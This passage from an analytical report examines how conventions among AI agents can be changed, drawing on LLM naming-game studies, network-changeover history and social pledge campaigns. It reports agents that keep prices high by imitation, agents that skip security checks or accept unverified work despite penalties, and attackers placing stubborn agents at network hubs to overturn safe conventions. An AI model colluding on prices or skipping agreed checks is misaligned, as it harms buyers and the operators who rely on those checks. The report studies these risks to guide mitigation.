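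The threshold model that Andreoni and colleagues tested correctly predicted in 96 per cent of instances whether a group would abandon a norm that had become harmful. Many groups kept such norms even when participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Giving everyone a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups to change, much as the theory of common knowledge would suggest. For AI agents, the critical mass can likewise depend partly on choices about penalties. Operators who instruct their agents to reject any unfamiliar message format raise the penalty for nonconformity, and with it the number of agents that must change before the rest follow.

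### Naming games among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeated the naming game with agents built on language models. The usual population was 24 copies of one model. In each interaction:

1. the program picks two agents at random;
2. each agent reads the rules and a record of its last five interactions, including both choices and its score;
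3. each chooses a name, in this case a single letter, from a list in random order;
4. both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't;
5. each adds the result to its record, and the oldest entry drops out.

The agents had instructions to maximise their own points, and their prompt did not mention a wider population. Every population still settled on one letter, usually within fifteen rounds. Each round had as many interactions as there were agents.

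To measure the critical mass, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with successful uses of one letter, then added a committed minority that always used another. The minority needed to flip the population ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70b-Chat. The range partly reflects different set-ups, since the Llama-3-70B population was twice as large as the others and its agents remembered only three interactions. With Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two conventions collapsed without any committed agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

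The cause of this variation could well outlast those models. With no history, a Llama-3.1 agent chose Q and M about equally often. It nearly always repeated its letter after a success and switched after a failure. By the third interaction, though, swapping the letters in an agent's history no longer simply swapped its choices. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulate until the population strongly favours one letter. A committed minority can then introduce that letter easily but has difficulty removing it.

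Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured these asymmetries for eight words, using four fairly small open models. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the thresholds were closer, at 21 and 29 per cent. Some changes were impossible however large the committed group, and others happened without one. The critical mass needed to displace a convention therefore depends on which convention would replace it.

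If changing one word directly to another is too hard, a committed group can first establish a third word and then replace that. Fewer than one in ten of these two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route. Occasionally, the two steps can also establish a word that no direct campaign could.

### Group size and networks

Testing a few dozen agents may not reveal the critical mass for a deployment of thousands, because population size can affect how often agents settle on a particular convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, studied this effect in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running a language model for every choice is too slow with thousands of agents, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history and used those probabilities to simulate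 the population. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the favoured word in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with a hundred, and essentially all runs with a thousand.

Group size can even reverse the result. For another pair of words, single Llama agents leaned towards one, but groups of six or more tended towards the other. These figures concern which convention emerges when none exists yet. In the work on indirect tipping, the critical mass also changed with population size, rising for some pairs and falling for others, before settling at a stable value in large populations.

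In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same tables to place 10,000 simulated agents on networks. In the most uneven network, a few hubs had many partners and most agents had few. The median critical mass there was 3 per cent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest partners. Hubs are effective because they take part in many interactions.

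The network's structure can affect the critical mass even when there are no hubs. The table gives median critical masses for committed agents in random positions, first where each agent has four fixed partners and then where any two agents can meet. "Favoured" means the convention the population tends to settle on by itself.

| Model | Replacing the favoured convention: four partners / anyone | Replacing the other convention: four partners / anyone |
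|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% / 17% | 5% / 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% / 29% | 10% / 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% / 44% | 7% / 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% / 24% | 0.3% / 0.2% |

For most of these models, a convention is easier to overturn on a network than in tests where every agent can meet every other. Llama's favoured convention is the exception. These are again older models, and nobody knows whether newer ones would behave like most of them.

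A network may also fail to settle on one convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks, giving every agent three partners. More conventions coexisted in the networks with tighter clusters and longer paths between agents. Longer memory made these networks settle into their divided state sooner, but it slowed settling in the better-mixed ones. An operator trying to replace a convention in a divided market might therefore need to reach a separate critical mass in each cluster.

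### From arbitrary names to harmful conventions

In the naming games, agents are rewarded only for matching, no name earns more than another, and agents act on their last few interactions. Users of a harmful protocol also want to match their partners, and would accept a better protocol if their partners used it. But they also have contracts, security reviews and software that an operator must rewrite, and many agents use the protocol their code specifies regardless of what their recent partners did. For those agents, the critical mass is a share of operators, and it depends more on what switching costs the operators than on how a model uses its interaction history.

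Where a language model does choose the protocol, it might favour one that appears often in its training text, which would usually be the older one. Introducing the better protocol could then require a much larger critical mass than bringing the old one back.

The experiments also assume that some agents will commit to the new convention, even though doing so lowers their earnings. In the hundred-agent market, forty agents committed to B earn 2.40 each until others join them, down from 4. A few well-connected agents could change the convention with a smaller total loss, but an attacker can use the same positions. Passaro and colleagues present their result about hubs mainly as a weakness, since a handful of stubborn agents could overturn a safe convention without hacking anything. Nothing in a naming game makes the better convention harder to dislodge. In the protocol game, the payoffs give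 B some protection, because more than 60 per cent of agents would have to return to A before the rest followed, but that protection could disappear if the agents' model was biased towards A.

The idea of a critical mass fails to transfer to collusion for a more basic reason. A critical mass exists in the protocol game because each agent that moves to B makes B more attractive to the others, and once everyone has moved, nobody wants to go back. In the two-seller price game, a seller who undercuts alone profits at once, and only the expected loss in later rounds deters it. Once both sellers charge the low price, both would prefer to return to the high price together.

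One seller that always charges the low price leads the other to lower its price too, so in that narrow sense the critical mass is a single seller. But if that seller leaves the market, the remaining sellers have a strong incentive to restore the high price, whereas a population that has adopted a new name keeps it after the committed agents leave. The number of undercutting firms needed to keep prices low in a real market depends partly on how much they can produce and how long they stay, which a naming game doesn't measure.

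Passaro and colleagues mention the prices set by autonomous pricing agents among the conventions their work is relevant to. It could be relevant to agents that keep prices high by imitating others. Most of the prompted pricing agents tested so far did not retaliate when a rival undercut them, and some of them may be following the price history much as a naming-game agent follows its record. A committed minority might shift the prices of such agents, but nobody has yet measured how large that minority would have to be, and the agents' operators would have a financial reason to shift the prices back.

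## Changing everyone on a fixed date

In the hundred-agent protocol market, a minority that moves first to protocol B loses income until other operators follow. If all hundred moved at the same moment, each one's income would rise straight from 4 to 6. A changeover date, which engineers call a flag day, is an announced moment when all participants move to a new rule. A public date gives each operator a reason to expect the others to move, but some will miss it or ignore it, so someone may also have to shut off the old rule.

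The alternative is a gradual transition, in which the old and new rules run side by side until the old one falls out of use. This can work for protocols, since a computer can run two at once, but not for changing which side of the road people drive on.

### ARPANET, 1 January 1983

The ARPANET was the American research network from which the internet grew. Its computers, called hosts, exchanged data using the Network Control Program (NCP), which was unsuitable for the newer radio and satellite networks. In the July 1980 *ARPANET Newsletter*, Haughney (1980) told the people responsible for the hosts that two new protocols, TCP and IP, would replace NCP over the next three years, and advised them to start budgeting for the work.

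*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a fixed date at the end of a gradual transition. Every organisation had to start converting its hosts by January 1982, the last was to finish in November, and NCP would go out of service on 1 January 1983.

During that transition, hosts with only NCP could not communicate directly with hosts that had only TCP, so some hosts running both had to act as relays. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, a calculation he called rather speculative. In January 1982, with 178 NCP-only and 2 TCP-only hosts, the result was 356. He expected it to peak at 3,825 in September (85 × 45) and fall to zero at the end of the year. The calculation leaves out hosts running both protocols. If the original 200 hosts had instead been split evenly between NCP only and TCP only, the result would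 have been 10,000.

Somebody has to pay for relays between the two groups as long as they coexist. BTW Media's *the flag day that changed authority governance after tcp ip cutover* points out that a deadline shifts this cost to the organisations that haven't converted.

The network's managers rehearsed shutting off NCP. In the newsletter that Haughney had started, they announced a four-hour trial on 1 October 1982 and 24-hour trials on 15 November, 13 December and 14 December. The switching computers that carried traffic between hosts would reject every NCP message and reply that communication was "administratively prohibited". The computers would do the same after 1 January, so the trials showed each organisation what would happen if it had not switched to TCP/IP by then. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, remembered only two shut-offs, meant to show that the managers could do it.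 He had spent almost five years getting programmers to write TCP/IP for as many operating systems as possible before he pressed for a compulsory date.

Even so, many hosts were not ready. On 23 December, Howard Wactlar wrote on Carnegie Mellon University's bulletin board that the university had reasonably stable communication with only a handful of sites under the new protocols (Nedved, Lamb and Wactlar, 1982, *Arpanet Protocol Thread*). He expected several months of poor service. The software for one of the university's systems had come out only eight days earlier.

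The managers blocked NCP on schedule but exempted some hosts. Andy Malis, who wrote the filter, recalled that it could exempt hosts individually (message quoted in Fidelman, 2013, *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*). An organisation seeking an exemption had to justify it and supply a conversion schedule, by post if it had already been cut off from the network. In mid-January, 44 addresses had exemptions, including one at the information centre that distributed the newsletter. All but one of the exemptions had an end date, the latest being 1 May.

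Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, reported how many hosts accepted mail connections over TCP:

| Date | Hosts accepting mail | Share of all hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 63 of 315 | 20% |
| 28 December 1982 | 72 of 314 | 23% |
| 4 January 1983 | 124 of 315 | 39% |
| 22 February 1983 | 178 of 325 | 55% |

They thought 89 per cent was the most anyone could expect, since some hosts offered no such service or were switched off. The week of the shut-off added 52 hosts, nearly as many as the next seven weeks together. The deadline clearly had an effect, but it didn't convert every host immediately. The survey is also an imperfect measure of compliance because, as BTW Media notes, it included hosts on other networks, which the ARPANET's managers could not compel to change.

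### Sweden, 3 September 1967

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although their neighbours on land drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9 per cent voted to keep driving on the left. In 1963 the government nevertheless asked parliament to approve a change during 1967, a special commission to run it, and a motor vehicle tax to pay for it (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963). The government also wanted the power to set the exact date (Riksdagen, 1963). Parliament approved the change by almost six to one, according to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*.

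For most of these voters, then, driving on the left was not a participant trap they wanted to leave. The government wanted the change mainly because traffic across the borders was growing. Delay had raised the price. Baldwin reports official estimates of 16 million kronor for a change in 1943 and 215 million for one in 1959, and a final figure of more than 600 million. Some of the rise must reflect inflation, but there were also far more vehicles, signals and junctions to convert.

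The commission had more than three years to prepare. Workers put up signs for the new side in advance and covered those that would have misled drivers. They painted the new road markings in white, and drivers were told to follow the old yellow ones until the changeover and the white ones afterwards. Bus companies bought 1,500 new buses with doors on both sides.

The commission did not let drivers rehearse. In simulator tests, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had stayed on the left throughout. Trials worked on the ARPANET partly because a computer can go back to its old program without making more mistakes. An AI agent based on a language model may make more mistakes after switching back, as the drivers did, if it keeps a record of the trial, though nobody seems to have tested this.

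Traffic stopped for five hours early on a Sunday morning in most of the country, and for 28 hours in Stockholm. It started again on the right under lower speed limits, with nearly 150,000 volunteers at crossings during the first days. After that, the new rule needed little enforcement, because a driver who kept left would meet oncoming cars.

Baldwin found that in the first two months after the switch, fatal accidents were far below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average. FIA's *Motormännens Riksförbund (M) celebrates 50 years of driving on the right* reports half as many fatal accidents as in the same months of 1966. Injuries involving bicycles and mopeds were above average in the first few weeks. In a survey, the average driver admitted slipping back to the left at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first.

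So people were making more mistakes, but fewer of them died. Lower speeds and extra care are the most likely explanation, and such care wears off. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* says that insurance claims fell by 40 per cent and returned to their old level after two years. That fall is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's average total for the first two months, although the two figures measure different things.

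### DNS Flag Day, 1 February 2019

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A program called a resolver looks up the address by querying the server responsible for the name. EDNS, an extension from 1999, lets resolvers add options to their queries. A server that doesn't understand the options should return an error, but some old servers and firewalls ignored such queries. A resolver that got no answer couldn't tell whether the server was faulty or the message had been lost, so it waited and then tried again without the options.

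This workaround slowed lookups and made new features harder to introduce. It also hid the fault. The sites still worked, so their owners had no reason to repair anything. But if only one resolver had dropped the workaround, it would have looked broken to its users, who could still reach the same sites through its competitors.

The makers of four widely used resolver programs (BIND, Knot Resolver, PowerDNS Recursor and Unbound) therefore agreed to remove it from new versions at about the same time. Large public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's, joined them. After that, a faulty site would fail on many resolvers at once, and its owner would get the blame. Site owners could test their domains beforehand on a public web page. Servers that returned a proper error kept working, and there were no widespread outages.

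An internet provider running its own resolver kept the workaround until it installed the new version, which could be months after the fixed date.

### IPv6, with no date for switching off the old version

The version of IP that the ARPANET adopted, now called IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published the first specification of its successor, IPv6, in 1995. A device using only one version can't communicate directly with a device using only the other, so most operators that adopt IPv6 keep IPv4 as well.

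The protocol market illustrates why this is slow. Suppose operators can keep A and add B for a fee of 0.5. If a share x of the market has done so, an operator with both earns 6x + 4(1 − x) − 0.5, or 3.5 + 2x, while an operator with only A still earns 4. Adding B is therefore worthwhile only if x is above a quarter. The first operator to add B risks only the fee, but gets almost nothing for it. If B were worth 5 instead of 6, x would have to exceed a half.

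The benefit of IPv6 shrank in a similar way. Network operators learned to put many devices behind one shared IPv4 address, so a shortage of addresses did not force them to change. Operators that added IPv6 usually still had to support IPv4 for everyone else, so they saved little. Google's public statistics showed nearly half of its users connecting over IPv6 in 2025, thirty years after the first specification.

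Large websites switched on IPv6 together on publicly announced dates, for a day in June 2011 and permanently in June 2012. Nobody switched off IPv4 on either date, so anyone who hadn't adopted IPv6 could carry on as before.

DNS Flag Day worked on a system with hundreds of millions of names because a few organisations controlled a step that most lookups passed through, and because most servers already complied. Scale matters, but this case counts against the argument in InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* that a shut-off was feasible with some 400 hosts and is impossible with tens of millions.

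### What a dated changeover needs

The four cases suggest five conditions that make a fixed date workable.

| Condition | ARPANET | Sweden | DNS Flag Day | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known list of participants | Yes, a table of hosts | Vehicles, but not pedestrians or cyclists | No, but anyone could test a domain | No |
| A party able to cut off the old rule | Yes, on the ARPANET itself | Yes, the state | Yes, resolver makers and operators acting together | No |
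| Tested replacement | Partly | Yes, in neighbouring countries | Yes | Yes |
| Visible date | Yes | Yes | Yes, among engineers | Only for switching IPv6 on |
| Tolerable failure | Yes, mostly delayed mail and lost connections | Only with slower traffic | Yes, a few unreachable sites | No, if IPv4 stopped now |

The list of participants seems the least necessary. The Swedish commission had no register of pedestrians and reached them through schools, employers and the media. The ARPANET's managers went ahead with partly tested software because they could exempt hosts that were in trouble. In all three completed changes somebody could withdraw the old rule, but nobody can do that for the move to IPv6. Four cases can't prove that this power matters most, but the payoffs support that view, because participants have little reason to hurry off the old rule while their partners still accept it.

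A changeover needs more enforcement when holdouts can still deal with each other. Swedish drivers who preferred the left couldn't have used it safely while everyone else drove on the right, but two NCP hosts could have kept exchanging mail for years if the switching computers hadn't blocked them.

### Setting a date for deployed agents

Operators of AI agents on an open network may not know one another, and the protocol's maintainer may not know who they are. Some agents will run on forgotten accounts, with nobody reading the announcements. Others will use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no supplier can update or recall those copies. A marketplace that requires every agent to register is in a much better position, because it has a list of them and can refuse them access.

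DNS Flag Day suggests a way to change agents without a complete list of them. Its organisers didn't have to find every faulty server, because they changed the programs that the owners depended on to connect users to those servers. If the largest buyers' agents all refused an insecure message format from a certain date, a seller's forgotten or open-weight agent that still used the format would stop getting orders, and its owner would have a reason to look at it. The buyers would have to act together, since one that refused alone would lose suppliers to its competitors. Refusing is easier where the protocol has rules about versions.

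Operators also need different amounts of time to test a new version. A hobbyist may need an afternoon, while a bank may need months. Waiting for the slowest operator could postpone the date indefinitely. The ARPANET kept its date and granted named exemptions that expired, which also left a public list of who was late. Short trial shut-offs would help find the forgotten agents, because somebody usually complains when a service stops.

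Automatic updates remove much of this difficulty. A company that hosts agents for a thousand operators can change all the agents overnight, and a supplier that retires a model sets a date by which every operator using it must switch. But installing a new rule may not change what an agent does. Cahyono's language-model agents often kept to an old habit that their records supported, much as Swedish drivers slipped back to the left side of the road, so the update may also have to address the agents' memories.

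A fixed date is much less useful against collusion. An authority could order every seller to reset its pricing agent on the same day, but sellers would still earn more at the high price, and agents that keep learning could return to it. The switches to driving on the right and to TCP/IP lasted because each participant wanted to do what the others were now doing.

### All at once or in stages

Changing everyone at once spreads a faulty rule as fast as a good one. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to customers' computers around the world, crashing about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company later promised to release such updates in stages.

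In a staged rollout, a small group changes first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. Operators lose little from staging if updated agents can still deal with the others, but a lot if they can't. Suppose the hundred operators move from A to B in ten weekly groups of ten, each agent can use only one protocol, and payoffs are weekly. Over the first nine weeks, the average operator earns a total of 28.5, compared with 54 if everyone had moved in the first week and 36 if nobody had moved. If B is sound, staging the change loses the average operator 25.5 compared with moving everyone at once.

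Now suppose B has a fault that makes it worthless, and the operators discover this after a week and return to A. Each operator loses 4 if they all move at once, and 0.76 on average if they move in stages. Staging reduces the loss by only 3.24, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 89 per cent.

Staging can be the better choice if a fault does lasting damage, such as leaking customers' data. If each agent that has used B loses a further amount L, staging saves 3.24 + 0.9L. At a 5 per cent chance of a fault, staging is better once L exceeds about 535, which is more than two and a half years of ordinary earnings on A. If agents can run both protocols during the rollout, they all stay in contact. Staging then costs each operator 12.3 in delayed benefits, plus the fee for running both, so a much smaller danger justifies it.

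Operators can also combine the two approaches. They could install B in stages while still using A, test it between volunteers, and switch A off on the fixed date. This is roughly what Postel planned for the ARPANET, and it leaves less to go wrong on that day.

Returning to A after the date is harder than restoring one program. Once everyone uses B, an operator that goes back to A alone has no partners, so operators would have to switch back together on a new signal. They would need to keep A installed for a while and agree beforehand who may give that signal. They would also need a deadline for removing A, because attackers can exploit an insecure protocol as long as agents can still use it.

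## Public pledges to abandon a harmful practice

When nobody had the power to end a harmful practice on a fixed date, people who depended on one another occasionally abandoned it by publicly promising each other to stop. The best-studied pledges concern footbinding in China and female genital cutting in Africa, which gravely harmed girls whose parents loved them and wanted them to marry well.

### Why one family could not stop alone

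Footbinding began when a girl was about six to eight. Her family bent her smaller toes under the foot and kept it bandaged day and night so that it stayed about four inches long. This caused years of extreme pain, left women largely housebound, and may have killed one girl in ten. Infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, removes external genital tissue and closes the wound except for a small opening. It can lead to infection, infertility and death in childbirth.

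Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding and infibulation persisted because parents feared their daughters would not marry without them. Where nearly every bride has undergone the practice, families treat it as a sign that she will be faithful, so a daughter who is spared may not find a husband. Mackie believes that both practices began as ways for rulers to guard their many consorts, and that the marriage market kept the practices going long afterwards.

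On this account, even parents who oppose the practice continue it. Mackie cites Raqiya Abdalla's 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 per cent of both the women and the men wanted to abolish female genital cutting, but 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. These answers are consistent with a participant trap, though the sample was small and unusually well educated.

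China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding by edict in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847, but both attempts failed.

### The paired pledge

In 1874 missionaries in China founded an anti-footbinding society for their converts, borrowing the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women founded a national society in Shanghai in 1895, aimed at the non-Christian elite. Chinese reformers set up their own in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members.

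The promise about sons changed what a family could expect if it stopped cutting. In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out a simple model of the convention account before criticising it. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Suppose a successful marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff and cutting subtracts 2. These numbers only rank the outcomes and can't measure the harm to a girl.

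If every family cuts its daughters, each gets a payoff of 8. A family that stops alone gets 0. If a tenth of families stop but still meet partners at random, each of them can expect only 1. But if those families also promise that their sons will marry uncut women, and look for matches among themselves, each can get up to 10. The pledge has to include sons because the uncut daughters would otherwise have no husbands.

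A small association offers few marriage partners, so Mackie reasons that it must reach a minimum size before its members are better off than under the old custom. After that, each new family widens the choice for the others, which gives members a reason to recruit. Once the share of families in the marriage market that have stopped footbinding passes a tipping point, the rest follow. The associations also taught people that footbinding was harmful and that the rest of the world did not practise it. As parents came to value bound feet less, both the minimum size and the tipping point fell.

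Mackie writes that families are no longer tempted to break the pledge once the association reaches its minimum size. This seems inconsistent with his own diagram, in which, until the whole marriage market tips, a member family would still do better by binding its daughter's feet. Something else had to keep families to their word until then, and Mackie points to the honour a family would lose by breaking a public promise.

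In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive generations of girls, since older women with bound feet were still alive. Such a sudden end fits the collapse of a convention better than a gradual change in taste, but it doesn't show that pledges caused it. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that her respondents almost never remembered any campaign against footbinding. The practice was more common where girls did work such as household textile production, and she argues that it declined as cheap factory goods displaced that work.

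Mackie replies that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that footbinding disappeared for good while other customs affecting women changed unevenly. Even 300,000 members were less than 0.1% of China's population, so the pledges could have changed the countryside only by example. The case that the pledges helped end footbinding is stronger for the cities, where the societies were active and the practice ended first.

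### Village declarations in Senegal

Mackie proposed similar associations for Africa. He later recounted learning in 1998 that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had already made such pledges without knowing of his article. The villages had worked with Tostan, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1991 that runs classes for adults, mostly women. According to UNICEF's *Évaluation à long terme du programme de Tostan au Sénégal* (2008), Tostan first suggested a public declaration, and the women of the Malicounda class carried it out.

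Diop, Faye and colleagues (2004), in *The Tostan program*, describe how the approach worked in the Kolda region from 2001:

1. Tostan and its partners chose 90 villages in groups of about ten neighbours.
2. About 30 people in each village attended classes three times a week on human rights, problem solving, hygiene and women's health.
3. Participants discussed what they had learned with relatives and neighbours, and committees from different villages met to agree on joint action.
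4. On 5 June 2002, representatives of about 300 villages gathered at Karcia and declared that their communities would abandon cutting.

Neighbouring villages mattered because their families intermarried. One village head said that if his village stopped and another did not, girls from his village might not find husbands in the other. Most people did not attend the declaration. Among women who had taken the classes and had heard about it, 26 per cent went and 69 per cent expected people to respect it. Among women in the same villages who had not taken the classes, the figures were 7 and 45 per cent.

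### Declared and measured abandonment

To check whether families did what their representatives had promised in declarations, Diop and colleagues compared 20 of the programme villages with 20 similar villages elsewhere in the region. They asked parents about daughters aged up to ten. In the programme villages, the share of uncut girls rose from 46 per cent to 60 per cent among participants' daughters and to 64 per cent among other families' daughters. In the comparison villages, it stayed at 48 per cent.

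The improvement among families who had not attended the classes suggests the change spread within villages. But the figures depend on parents' reports, and Senegal had recently outlawed cutting. One woman said people were frightened because a family nearby had gone to prison. Fear of the law may therefore have led some parents to stop cutting and others to hide it. Diop and colleagues also believe some families had begun to cut girls at a younger age, though the share of uncut girls under two barely changed in the programme villages.

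People's stated intentions can change much more than their behaviour. By Ball's account of a later article on the same study, the share who intended to have their daughters cut fell from 71 to 12 per cent among participants, and from 89 to 54 per cent in the comparison villages. Yet the share of uncut girls in the comparison villages did not change. Some delay is natural, because many of the girls had been cut before the study began.

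UNICEF's evaluation looked at longer-term effects. In 2006 its researchers surveyed about 900 women in 53 villages, at least six years after the declarations:

| Villages | Women cut | Daughters aged 0–9 cut |
|---|---|---|
| Tostan classes and a declaration | 64% | 15% |
| Declaration without Tostan classes at the time | 81% | 8% |
| Neither | 87% | 47% |

Cutting was clearly less common among girls in the villages that had joined a declaration, but it persisted in all three groups. The villages with classes had started from a lower rate, and the researchers had no earlier survey to compare with. The 8 per cent figure is weaker evidence for declarations on their own than it looks, because it comes from only seven villages. When interviewers looked for villages that had declared without classes, they could use only two, since the others had received the classes later. Most people in these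 villages had played little part in the declaration, and some representatives had attended thinking it was a neighbouring village's celebration.

The interviewers could no longer find the committees that were supposed to follow up the declarations. *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme on the abandonment* (Diop, Moreau and Benga, 2008) recommended more support for villages after they declare. Together, the evaluations make it likely that the whole programme reduced cutting, but they can't separate the effect of the public promise from that of the classes or the law.

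### The evidence from Sudan

If families practice female genital cutting mainly because other families do, then almost all families or almost none should practice it within each group that intermarries. *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson et al., 2015) tested this prediction in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira.

The researchers studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school instead of relying on parents. Families in the area usually have a girl cut by the summer before she starts school, and colour her feet with henna at that time. Photographers recorded traces of henna on the girls' toenails, and doctors asked each girl about cutting during a routine medical examination.

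Cutting rates were spread fairly smoothly between the extremes, except in one community where the rate was 100 per cent, so the communities did not divide into two kinds. Efferson and colleagues also surveyed 2,458 adults to check whether a community might contain two separate marriage pools, one that cuts and one that doesn't. In every community, some families said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and some said they wouldn't. A larger model that allowed for separate pools still predicted no stable mixture within a community. In another test, 2,260 adults sorted positive and negative words alongside drawings of cut and uncut girls. Their scores formed a single peak close to neutral, whereas two opposing norms should have produced two clusters.

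Efferson and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, in which families are trapped together, can't be right for these communities, though they don't claim that marriage prospects are irrelevant to every family. Religion or ideas about femininity may lead some parents to value cutting for its own sake, and such parents would continue even if everyone around them stopped. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, told the University of Zurich that a declaration might then only bring together families already inclined to stop. The study didn't test declarations, so it doesn't contradict the declines in cutting measured in Senegal.

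Defenders of the convention account can reply that families depend on each other in more ways than marriage. Mackie had widened his account to include social approval and punishment before the Sudanese study appeared, and his 1996 article also allowed for families with different views and for overlapping marriage markets. A researcher in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point* suggests that one household might stop once half of its community has, while another waits for 70 per cent. If these thresholds vary widely, families can influence each other without dividing sharply into two groups. But this version loses the original's most attractive prediction, that everyone follows once a single threshold is passed.

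Differences between families also affect whom a campaign should recruit. Suppose that of 100 families, 30 are willing and will stop once 10 per cent of the community has, 40 are cautious and will stop once half has, and 30 are resistant and will stop only if a campaign persuades them directly. The campaign can persuade any 30 families. If it picks the 30 willing ones, no others follow. If it picks a representative group (9 willing, 12 cautious and 9 resistant), the other 21 willing families follow, which brings the total to 51. The remaining 28 cautious families then stop as well, for a total of 79.

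Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr reached a similar conclusion using models published in 2020. They found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit how far change spreads, and that recruiting a representative group is usually safer than recruiting the most willing. They also warned that change may not spread if people regard the practice as part of their group's identity. In one village in the Kolda programme, for example, the head wanted the classes closed because people saw them as an attack on their traditions and on Islam.

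### Pledges among operators of AI agents

The comparison with AI agents is narrow. Parents were deciding about their daughters' bodies and futures, whereas an operator is deciding about software. In both cases, though, a participant may lose by stopping alone and gain by stopping with the right partners.

Finding those partners matters more than gathering many signatures. In the protocol market, a group that moves to B is better off if each member does more than two-thirds of its business with other members, whether the group has ten members or ninety. Suppose freight companies' agents deal with shippers' agents and rarely with each other. A pledge among the freight companies alone would resemble a pledge that covered only daughters. The shippers would have to sign too, promising to place orders through B while the freight companies promise to accept them.

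Operators can make conditional, public promises more easily than villages can, because they can enforce commitments in code and record them in a shared register. The campaign example gives them a reason to approach reluctant operators early, since a register filled with enthusiasts may persuade nobody else. Breaches are a minor problem for a well-chosen group moving to a better protocol, because any operator that went back to A would lose most of its partners, and those partners would notice immediately.

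Some norms between agents are harder to police because violations are hidden. If two agents agree to skip a security check, both may benefit and neither has a reason to report it. Mackie thought pledges might matter even more for infibulation than for footbinding because outsiders can't see whether other families have stopped, but this also makes a broken pledge hard to detect. Operators would need an independent tester who deals with their agents without warning. If an agent skips the check in 5 per cent of its dealings, 59 random tests give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If it skips the check in 1 per cent, the tester needs 299 tests for the same chance.

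Operators may also need a substitute for family honour. Each could leave a deposit that it loses if a tester catches its agent cheating. If phantom restaurant bookings earn an operator 20 a day and a tester takes 30 days to catch the agent, the deposit must exceed 600 to make cheating unprofitable.

An operator can sign in good faith and still have an agent that breaks the pledge. Cahyono's agents, for example, often kept accepting unverified work despite a penalty. An operator whose agent behaved this way would still meet a pledge to "instruct our agents to complete the check". A better pledge would promise a result that a tester can measure, such as the share of dealings in which the agent completes the check. Operators should test both fresh copies and agents that have kept their working records, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

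Pledges are least useful where participants disagree about the change or profit from the present pattern. If all buyers pledged that their agents would stop stating their budgets first, sellers would do better to accept this than to lose every deal, so one side's pledge could shift the norm at the other side's expense. Sellers whose agents keep prices high do not want to sign a pledge. A public promise between them about prices would more likely keep prices up, and could break competition law.

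## Maverick firms and agents deployed to disrupt collusion

Sellers whose agents keep prices high won't pledge to lower them. Buyers may still get lower prices if one seller earns more by undercutting the rest, or is paid to undercut them. Competition lawyers call a firm a "maverick" if its independent conduct keeps its rivals from coordinating. A disruptive agent is one that somebody deploys, or requires a seller to use, to keep sellers from coordinating in the same way.

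### Mavericks in merger law

Authorities usually consider mavericks when another firm wants to buy one. In *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, Baker (2002) argued that American courts should build their analysis of coordination around the maverick, because coordination is often incomplete and the maverick is the firm that holds prices down. Suppose four sellers want to charge 10, but a fifth refuses to go above 8 and would take their customers if they charged more. The price may well stay at 8 if two of the four merge, but it will probably rise to 10 if one of them buys the fifth. When nobody can identify the maverick or tell how a merger would affect its incentives, Baker would still presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market does harm.

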